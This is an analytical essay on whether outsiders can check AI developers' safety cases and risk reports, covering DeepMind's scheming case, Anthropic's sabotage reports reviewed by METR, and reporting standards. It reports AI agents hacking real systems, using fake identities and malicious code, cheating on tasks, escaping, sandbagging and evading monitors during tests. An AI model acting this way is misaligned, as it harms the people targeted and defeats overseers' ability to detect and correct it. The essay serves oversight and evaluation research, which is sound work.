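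The inability argument will matter less if developers can show that their models rarely try to misbehave, a question the 2025 case set aside. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with a version of the testing software designed to provoke it. These rates are too high for developers to drop the inability argument.

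Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published six days before the date on the review, also downgraded the critical level for stealth and situational awareness to a "tracked" level with nearly the same definition. A model that reaches the tracked level will get periodic assessments of the remaining risk, but DeepMind requires a safety case only at a critical level. So if a future model becomes too capable for the inability argument, that alone won't oblige DeepMind to write a new safety case.

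### How much the test results support

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in a real deployment.

Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, one on covering up evidence and one on getting forbidden content past a monitor. Two others counted weakly against it. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, although the reviewers think this measures persuasion more than stealth. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests require the model to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests.

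They graded the evidence in words, partly because the main disputes are about whether the tests resemble real deployments. Part of the evidence can still be put into numbers. DeepMind ran each test 50 times and counted it as solved if the model succeeded at least once. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

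p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 failures, this gives 5.8%. The table's last column shows how often a model with a true success rate of 2% would solve the test.

| Attempts | Highest true rate if all fail | Chance of solving the test at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 64% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | nearly 100% |

How worrying a 5.8% success rate would be depends on what happens after a failure. If overseers notice the first failed attempt and shut the model down, it gets one try. If they miss its failures and it can keep trying, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Readers therefore can't interpret the test results without knowing how the model is overseen, which the paper doesn't describe.

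Barrett and colleagues note that safety engineers typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the formula above, showing a probability that low through testing alone would take about three billion attempts with no successes.

More attempts at the same tests would give little information about other tasks because, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, an AI often passes or fails every attempt at a given task. Suppose a model failed all eleven situational awareness tests, and that these were a random sample of the ways such awareness could matter. At 95% confidence, the model could still succeed in up to 24% of those ways. With three distinct tests instead of eleven, the figure is 63%. DeepMind did not choose its tests at random, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a few new kinds of test would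 add more information than thousands of extra runs.

The comparison with "top human-level" stealth is also uncertain, because DeepMind had few human results and warned readers to take them with "a pinch of salt". If two out of five people passed a test, the 95% interval for the human success rate would run from about 5% to 85%, so a model that scored well below 40% might still be no worse than people.

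### Reruns on other models

The review did not include running any tests, although 15 of the 16 are publicly available. Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI tests, has four of the five stealth tests on its *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* page and all eleven situational awareness tests on a companion page. The missing stealth test, which involves swaying people's decisions, was probably left out because it needs human participants.

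Both pages report results, but none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On situational awareness, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet each solved the hard versions of three of the eleven tests. They solved ten, eight and ten of the easy versions, respectively. The reviewers objected that a model might fail because it is bad at using tools, not because it lacks awareness, and these results partly address that objection. In at least one easy version, the instructions tell the model which file to edit. If the other easy versions give similar help, the models failed most of the hard versions because they didn't notice what to do.

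Inspect Evals runs each test 10 times by default to save computation, which makes models look less capable than they do under DeepMind's procedure. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving a test at least once in 50 attempts, but only a 40% chance in 10. Anyone comparing their results with DeepMind's has to change the default first. Even then, the results will sometimes differ by chance. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, two teams that each run 50 attempts will disagree almost half the time about whether it solved the test.

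DeepMind has repeated the tests on later models. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests, with 50 attempts at each. DeepMind also looked for sandbagging, which the original case had not ruled out. It found transcripts in which the model clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but none in which it deliberately underperformed. The report includes only a few excerpts, so outsiders can't repeat the search. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warns that such awareness could cause tests to miss dangerous abilities that would appear in real use.

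In the next rerun, reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. DeepMind still placed it below the alert threshold, because its results on the other tests were inconsistent. The model card does not give the threshold, so a reader can't tell how close the model came.

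By the reviewers' description, all three of those tests belong to the group of nine with the same pattern. A model that can reliably notice and change a limiting setting in three of them seems to have the ability the group was meant to measure, and its failures on the rest may come from details of those tests. If so, the inability argument for Gemini 3.1 Pro depends mainly on stealth, where DeepMind found the model similar to Gemini 3 Pro. Without support from the group of nine, the argument is only as strong as the two useful stealth tests.

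### When the tested model is no longer available

Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models private and runs them on its own servers, so outsiders can test a version only while the company offers it. The model card cites the safety case for an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March 2025. Once Google withdraws such a version, outsiders can run the tests only on a different model.

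A different score could then come from the new model, the program that connects it to its tools, the number of attempts or chance. Reviewers would usually separate these by running the old model in the new setup as a control, but they can't do that once the old model is withdrawn. Gemini 3 Pro had this problem from the start, because DeepMind ran the stealth and situational awareness tests on a "similar earlier version" and inferred from other measurements that the released model would perform about the same.

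Withdrawing one model can also change the results for other models. The public version of the test on getting forbidden content past a monitor uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader, and Inspect Evals warns that a weaker grader makes the test much easier. If Google stops offering Gemini 2.5 Pro, every later score on that test will depend on which grader replaces it, and outsiders will no longer be able to compare the replacement with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

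Saved transcripts of all 50 attempts at each test would solve part of this. An outsider could rescore the attempts, look for sandbagging and check whether the model failed for the reasons DeepMind supposed. But they still couldn't try a different prompt or better tools, the changes most likely to reveal an ability the first tests missed. They could do that only if someone kept the old model running, at least for approved testers.

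### How the DeepMind case answers the five questions

DeepMind lists its claims, its tests and many of its doubts. It leaves out a definition of severe harm and a description of the oversight, both of which the argument needs.

The argument is published as a diagram that anyone can challenge step by step. The reviewers' main complaint about its form is that it places evidence directly under claims without explaining why test results should carry over to real deployments. Explanations of this kind make up much of their list of what developers should supply.

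Outsiders can run nearly all the tests, which is rare for a safety case, but they have only excerpts of DeepMind's transcripts and depend on Google for access to the model.

DeepMind admits that its pass thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary", so readers can at least see that they rest on judgement. But it does not estimate how much risk its unresolved doubts leave or explain why that risk is acceptable, so a critic has no figure to replace with their own.

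The safety case is hard to follow from one version to the next. The Gemini 3 Pro report refers to five stealth tests in one place and four in another, and gives results for a model that differs slightly from the released one. The four-month limit on the original case is good practice, but DeepMind has published new scores for later models without revising the argument, so readers have to work out which parts still hold.

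## Reviewing risk reports whose evidence is partly secret

The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case had only the published text. Since October 2025 Anthropic has let METR read the passages it removes from its risk reports, ask questions about them and publish a review. METR has accepted Anthropic's overall ratings of the risk from sabotage and from automated research, but often found the published arguments too weak to establish those ratings. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of the secret evidence, some of which METR had to take on trust from Anthropic.

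### The October 2025 pilot

Anthropic had promised to write a full argument about the risk from misaligned AI once its models became capable enough. It wrote one early for practice, mainly about Claude Opus 4. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) call *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a risk report because they only wanted to state how much risk they thought there was, and "safety case" might imply that Anthropic had met a level of risk set in advance.

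They rated the risk of sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible". Sabotage here means that an AI acts on its own, against its developers' intentions, and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The rating depends on three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning while carrying out complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

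Anthropic then went through nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and argued that each adds little risk.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of the risk report on 20 August, with its proposed redactions and replacement text. The team asked questions in a shared chat channel and read a parallel review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. METR published the questions but may not publish the answers.

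Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The correction matters because training can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, which makes the model look safer than it is. Readers of the public report could not have prompted this correction, because the first answer was private.

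METR couldn't check everything it was told. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to catch any misrepresentation, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also had no way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether Anthropic had reasonably balanced those reasons against the public interest, and whether any hidden passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR thought the redactions were justified. They were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They covered technical details of training, differences between models, and the state of internal research.

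The only hidden items that mattered to METR's assessment were the growth in effective compute behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR recommended summarising this material. Anthropic added some details about Opus 4.1 and a note that it had shared the compute estimate with METR, but kept the estimate secret. Readers therefore know which steps depend on hidden evidence, but can't tell whether that evidence is good.

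METR agreed that the risk was very low. It mainly disputed the claim about hidden reasoning. Training might teach a model to conceal things by habit, without thinking about it in words, and the model might learn to recognise tests the same way. METR thought this could weaken Anthropic's tests of the model's motives but still considered such concealment unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

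An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic fixed some problems in the text and answered others privately, and a few of the final issues were new.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR received it on 11 February 2026 and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and in March METR published separate reviews of the two versions. METR (2026) recommends the first review, because it is based on the report as METR originally received it. A review of only the revised text would not show how much METR had helped to improve it.

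METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR rated 15 of Anthropic's claims, agreeing with nine and mostly agreeing with five. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR doubted the evidence for two main reasons. The first was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is in a test. If Opus 4.6 could recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios, its good behaviour in them would reveal little. The second was that METR had seen bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not looked for cheating in the same way each time.

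The second was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought better tools could enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The system card, which Anthropic published with the model, reports that three of the 16 had at first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Anyone could have found this problem by comparing the two documents, without special access.

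The private evidence both reassured and worried METR at times. For example, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in its test of how well Opus 4.6 completes suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model probably performs worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

METR also withdrew three minor issues after Anthropic answered them privately. The revised report included only one of those answers, so a reader who shares either of the other two concerns must take METR's word that a good answer exists.

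After the revision, METR dropped two of its eight significant issues and six minor ones. One of the two significant issues was that Anthropic had attributed misalignment almost entirely to reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards good results, although earlier stages could also cause it. The other was that Anthropic hadn't made a falsifiable claim about which abilities sabotage would require. METR's list of resolved issues doesn't include the doubts about evaluation awareness and the staff survey.

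METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Five months later, Anthropic (2026) reported that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test. This happened before the public release, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement. But METR couldn't have considered this evidence in March, because Anthropic hadn't found it yet.

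Anthropic's first search for such incidents, over roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed this one. The company came across the relevant ones while assembling material to share with METR. The review process therefore helped uncover evidence that even full access in March would not have provided.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its argument

Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026 also covered automated research and development. It concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) accepted this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. If METR had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

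METR based its agreement on other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and since the release nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

METR criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no, though this makes little statistical difference. If 16 randomly chosen staff all say no, up to 17% of the whole staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. With 15 answers, the figure is 18%. A larger survey would narrow this range, but it wouldn't help if most staff misjudged the model in the same way. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions poorly.

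The argument also had a gap because Anthropic considered only the danger from full automation, and AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it. After Anthropic revised the section, METR published an updated review, as it had for the sabotage report. In the update, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

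In these reviews, METR rates the clarity of the developer's evidence and the soundness of its reasoning by what is in the report, but it uses evidence from any source to decide whether it agrees with a claim. METR may therefore agree with a claim because of evidence that isn't in the report, and a reader who has only the report may be unable to follow how METR reached its conclusion.

METR also does its own risk assessments, which don't depend on a developer's choice of questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An independent assessment lets METR estimate how much partial automation has happened, rather than only point out in a review that a developer has ignored it, but this requires far more access.

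### The August 2026 report and its two reviews

On 14 August, Anthropic published its next Risk Report, which is 186 pages long and has eight main claims in the misalignment part alone. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The report also covers Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic's staff were already using heavily.

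Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Anyone can read that review, but the assessment is about Claude models, so it is a poor substitute for an outsider's review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review, but thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

METR reviewed two sections of risk reports whose evidence was partly secret. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a fairly light check using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made small changes to the wording and method but did not change its conclusions.

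METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which SiliconANGLE describes as progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to help. In August, Anthropic held that it had not reached this point, though it was less confident than before.

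The review came out 16 weeks after the date the report covered. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months by METR's measurements, so they would have doubled roughly once in between. METR's verdict on the July models was therefore weak evidence about the models Anthropic had by November.

The same day, METR published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's redactions were much heavier than those in the 2025 pilot, partly because of the subject. Evidence about what makes AI research faster is useful to competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for removing it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

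Anthropic's formal control over the reviews has changed since the pilot, as has the access it gives:

| Review | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Full report, written and spoken answers, one staff interview | Check for confidential information | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Full report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redactions and a veto | Details in one minor issue |
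| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal report only | Redactions and a veto | Nothing |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Internal report and extensive company data | Redactions | Most of the key evidence in the accompanying assessment |

By November METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them.

### One incident, two investigations

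An outsider who runs a test can see what happened without asking the developer. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had deliberately given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

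Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 actions. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive people. AISI hadn't told them to stay off the internet. In August, AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real and how much it had believed it was in a fictional test.

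AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses in October. AISI had run the test, so it held the records and could rerun the scenario with changes. Anthropic had trained the Claude models and didn't need AISI's permission to study them.

AISI used a replay to investigate its open question. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI reports telling Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, although the model, when asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, but it is not conclusive, because a model that suspects a test may not believe what it is told.

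XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations identified Mythos 5 as the most aggressive model tested. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). This agreement is stronger evidence than either analysis alone, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer a milder verdict.

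AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less and also said more often that they were being tested. People disagree about whether the models behaved better because training had improved them or because they were better at detecting tests.

An invented example shows why the attack rates can't settle this. Suppose two models never attack when they suspect a test and attack 20% of the time when they don't. The older model suspects a test in 20% of runs, and the newer one in 90%.

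| Model | Runs without suspicion | Attack rate in those runs | Measured attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Newer | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The measured rate falls by a factor of eight, although the two models would be equally dangerous to a real target they didn't mistake for a test. Counting only the runs in which a model doesn't say it suspects a test would help, but a model can suspect one without saying so. METR had raised the same problem about Opus 4 a year earlier. AISI had more control than METR, whose pilot review had relied largely on material and answers from Anthropic, but being able to change its test and run it again did not solve this problem.

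Anthropic itself did the first analysis of the four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out its plan for METR to investigate them independently.

### Other developers

METR's publications list, *Updates*, includes five reviews of company risk reports up to 5 November 2026, all of them reviews of Anthropic's reports. METR had published no such review for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta by then, though Google DeepMind does publish safety arguments, such as its case on scheming.

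OpenAI has given METR confidential information in other settings. In 2025 it answered an assurance checklist about GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. But the checklist supported METR's own evaluation, and OpenAI had not written a full risk argument for METR to review.

In August 2026 OpenAI and METR published a joint investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI's agent escape gets an outside autopsy* (Linford, 2026) reports their finding that training had taught the agents to cheat on tasks and to coordinate with each other. This is a substantial finding for a company to endorse. But a joint investigation gives a single account, so readers can't compare the developer's view with the outsider's, as they can with Anthropic's report and METR's review.

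METR's Frontier Risk Report comes closest to covering all these companies in the same way. But it gives METR's view of the risk and doesn't show whether OpenAI, Google or Meta could justify their own views.

### A trusted reviewer or a checkable report

In most of its objections to the Opus 4.6 report, METR quotes the report and then gives a reason to doubt the inference. A careful reader of the public text could have raised many of these objections. Access to secret evidence was most useful for facts that only Anthropic held, such as the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning. It also let METR withdraw objections that had good answers, which a critic without that access would have kept pressing.

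A developer's veto may matter less than it seems. The developer would have allowed a favourable review anyway, so the veto alone doesn't make such a review less believable. The veto does make a missing review harder to interpret, and it may tempt reviewers to soften their criticism. But for Opus 4.6, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR's criticism in May was also blunt, which suggests that any softening was limited.

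The harder problem is that if METR misreads a confidential document, no outsider can find the error. METR is careful, yet it took until March 2026 to correct the mistake in its time-horizon code, and outsiders could at least refit those horizons from public data. The risk of misreading is especially worrying for the November assessment, because METR itself wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

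Some of the redacted details could help people misuse AI if published, and others would help competitors build stronger models. Adding reviewers also creates more places where secrets can leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody accessed sensitive information.

On balance, METR's word is good evidence that Anthropic did not leave out anything obviously alarming that it knew about. It is weaker evidence for a precise or disputed conclusion, such as an estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, where another expert with the same documents might reasonably disagree.

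### How the risk reports answer the five questions

Anthropic lists its claims and most of the evidence for them, and marks redactions where they occur. It is harder to notice that the reports also omit the private answers that resolved some of METR's doubts, because those omissions are unmarked.

The arguments are public apart from the redacted passages, so readers can challenge them claim by claim. METR complained that, in the pilot, Anthropic hadn't made clear which pieces of evidence were critical. A reader who refutes one piece may therefore not know whether the conclusion should change.

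Outsiders can test Anthropic's released models but not Model 2, and they don't have the full training records or most of the internal transcripts. AISI could rerun its own scenario, but an ordinary customer doesn't get a model with its cyber safeguards off.

Anthropic states its final judgements in words. A reader can see that one rating rose from "very low" to "low", but can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

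METR records versions better than most of the forecasters do, giving dates for each draft and listing the issues it dropped. But when it published its two Opus 4.6 reviews, it only expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March draft, and not necessarily in the same words. Readers could therefore end up comparing the second review with a text that METR had never reviewed.

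## What authors would have to publish

Secrecy explains only some of the gaps that have stopped outsiders from rerunning forecasts and safety cases. Lifland and Jurkovic had no secret to protect when they left the 10% in their growth curve unexplained, and neither did Carlsmith when he raised his total without giving new values for his six steps. Authors could fill most such gaps with a few pages of text and a folder of files. Several standards for reporting AI tests already call for similar material, but published reports often omit it, and none of these standards covers forecasts.

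### A forecast that others can rerun

| Publish | Contents | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Table of inputs | Value, range, source and date for each, and whether it is a measurement or a judgement | Nobody could tell why *AI 2027* used 10% |
| Dependence between inputs | Which values rise and fall together | Bates's mean risk was 9.6% or 17.3%, depending on this |
| Code | A runnable copy with fixed software versions, start date and random seed | The *AI 2027* code apparently started from the date on the user's computer |
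| Raw data | One row per measurement or respondent | ErnestScribbler could not test for a bias in METR's human times |
| Final adjustment | The model's date, the published date and the months added for each reason | Readers can't remove geopolitics from Lifland's 2030 |
| Sensitivity analysis | The effect of each input, and of important pairs | Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress looks harmless when changed alone |
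| Test against the past | Results from an earlier start date, beside what happened | The *AI 2027* authors missed a bug that a backward run exposed |
| Change log | Each version's date, changes and effect on the result | Carlsmith's six values no longer multiply to his estimate |

An outsider who has the code and data can run the sensitivity analysis and test the forecast against past outcomes without the authors' help. Authors should still do both, so they can fix mistakes before people rely on the forecast.

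Dependence between inputs is the hardest item to write down. One practical way to record it is to publish the simulated runs, with a row for each run giving every input and the resulting date. Someone who thinks time horizons double in under four months can keep only the rows where they do and read off the median date. The inputs linked to doubling time shift too, as the authors intended. This works less well near the edge of the authors' range. If a critic's view fits only 2% of 10,000 runs, 200 rows remain, and their median could fall anywhere between about the 43rd and 57th percentiles of a much larger sample of such runs. A critic whose view fits none of the runs needs the code to generate new ones.

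A random seed is a number that fixes a simulation's random draws, so that two people running the same code get the same answer. Without a shared seed, two simulations of 10,000 runs each can differ by about 1.3 percentage points by chance when the true figure is 30%. An outsider who gets 31% instead of 30% then can't tell whether the difference comes from chance or from an error.

Pairs of inputs matter because the effect of one can depend on the other. In Cotra's forecast, for example, faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward only if the cap on that progress is also removed.

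A model can easily pass a test against past years if the authors tuned it to those years. They should therefore say which data they used for tuning and reserve some years for testing.

### A sample entry for algorithmic progress

An entry for algorithmic progress, the input that Cotra set too low, might look like the one below. It uses the hand calculation based on Crox's update, in which effective compute must grow 200,000-fold from the end of 2024 and physical computation grows 4x a year.

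| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Yearly growth in the efficiency of training algorithms |
| Value | 3x |
| Range | 1.7x to 6x, the lowest and highest of three estimates, not a probability interval |
| Sources | 3x from Epoch AI, as used by Crox in 2025; 1.7x from Hernandez and Brown, 2020, for image recognition; 6x from Ho and colleagues, December 2025, for many tests on one scale |
| Adjustment | None, which assumes that efficiency grows as fast for automated research as for the tasks measured |
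| Upper limit | None |
| Linked inputs | Past growth in training compute; if that estimate is too high, this one is probably too low |
| Effect on the date | 1.7x gives spring 2031, 3x the end of 2029 and 6x late 2028 |
| What would change it | A developer's own measurements on its largest models |
| Last changed | December 2025, to add the 6x estimate |

In Cotra's case, the adjustment row would have shown how much she lengthened the measured halving time and that she had no rule for doing so. The next row would have listed her cap next to the rate it limits.

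### A safety case that others can review

Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's scheming case and then listed what developers should give reviewers. This checklist follows theirs but explicitly includes the numbers of attempts and failures, which readers need to work out how often the model could really succeed.

| Publish | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision | The exact claim, with its terms defined, and the decision it supports, if any |
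| System and setting | The model version, tools, memory and monitors; who uses the system, for what, and who can stop it |
| Tests | The tasks or a description of them, the prompts and tools, and the reasons for the pass thresholds |
| Results | Attempts and failures for each task, with sample transcripts and near misses |
| Link to real use | Why the test results should hold outside the test |
| Known defeaters | Each unresolved doubt, and why the developer accepts the remaining risk |
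| Expiry | A date, and the changes that would end the case sooner |
| Register of withheld evidence | Each missing item, the claim it supports, the reason for withholding it and who outside has seen it |

Barrett and colleagues also want developers to quantify the remaining risk, which may be too much to ask at present. The reviewers themselves found numbers too subjective for grading DeepMind's evidence, and developers would face the same difficulty. A reason stated in words would at least give critics something to dispute.

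An expiry date alone gives weak protection. At the pace METR measured in late 2026, time horizons grow about 2.2-fold in four months, the period DeepMind chose for its case. Barrett and colleagues add that developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities that the argument assumes models lack. An inability argument could instead lapse on a test result, such as a new model reliably solving three of the eleven situational awareness tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have met that condition, and DeepMind would have had to rewrite the argument.

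The register should cover redacted passages and other undisclosed evidence, such as the alert threshold used in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card. The entry for that threshold would record that the safety conclusion depends on it, why it is secret and whether any outsider has compared the scores with it. Anthropic already marks its redactions and has let METR review them, but readers can't tell from a mark in the text which conclusions would fail if the hidden evidence were wrong.

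### What STREAM requires

STREAM is the most detailed reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard applies to the reports that developers publish with new models, and its first version covers only question-and-answer or task-based tests of chemical and biological abilities.

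STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- how the test relates to a specific threat
- how the testers built and scored it
- how they got the model to do its best
- how the model performed
- how people or other systems performed
- what the developer concluded

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. For instance, one sample question with an answer earns half a point. For the full point, the developer must also say whether the sample is typical of the test.

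Another criterion covers what score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, novices get 60% on an easy multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, while a higher score would call for more testing. Readers can then check that the developer didn't change the threshold after seeing the score.

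STREAM rates only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can comply even if its tests are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the score to judge whether a model is safe. Developers can also get credit for details they withhold, as long as an independent party has seen them and vouches for them in the report. A report could therefore get full marks even if outsiders couldn't rerun any of its tests.

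### How published reports score

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, but no single report came close to that total. For any one test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria and the Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23.

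All three reports lacked sample questions, full details of how the testers prompted and equipped the model, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The reports came out before STREAM, so these scores don't show that developers ignored it. All three scorers had helped write STREAM, although they invited the companies to object to their ratings.

A missing detail can keep readers from noticing that a test is too easy. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which each question had a single right answer, and both scored 59%. The test's makers later ran a harder version that required models to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling and hidden o3's progress. OpenAI had named the format it used, but the makers hadn't yet published their recommended version, so readers had little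 reason to suspect a problem.

The Gemini report had a different gap, because it compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and scored about the same on the others. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who took the harder version of the virology test.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much broader survey, found even larger gaps in about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure, usually the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, the results came from just one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by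 more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases, though some of those differences could be due to chance.

These figures probably overstate how much developers leave out. Reuel and colleagues gathered results largely from leaderboards and standard file formats, so their software could miss a setting that a developer gave only in a long report. For results reported by both developers and outsiders, they found none of the basic settings in the developers' entries, and a figure of exactly zero suggests that some of the gap comes from the collection method. But an outsider who wants to rerun a test also has trouble finding a setting buried in a long report.

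### Newer standards

Government guidance has begun to cover more kinds of test. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidance on choosing, running and reporting automatically scored tests (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). An international network of AI institutes produced similar guidance in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

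STREAM's first version leaves out uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI's help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to report scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with confidence intervals. All three scores are useful because an AI can outscore people by more than it helps them. For example, if people alone score 20%, the AI alone 50% and people using the AI 35%, the AI is 30 points better than people but improves their results by only 15. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on such studies, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

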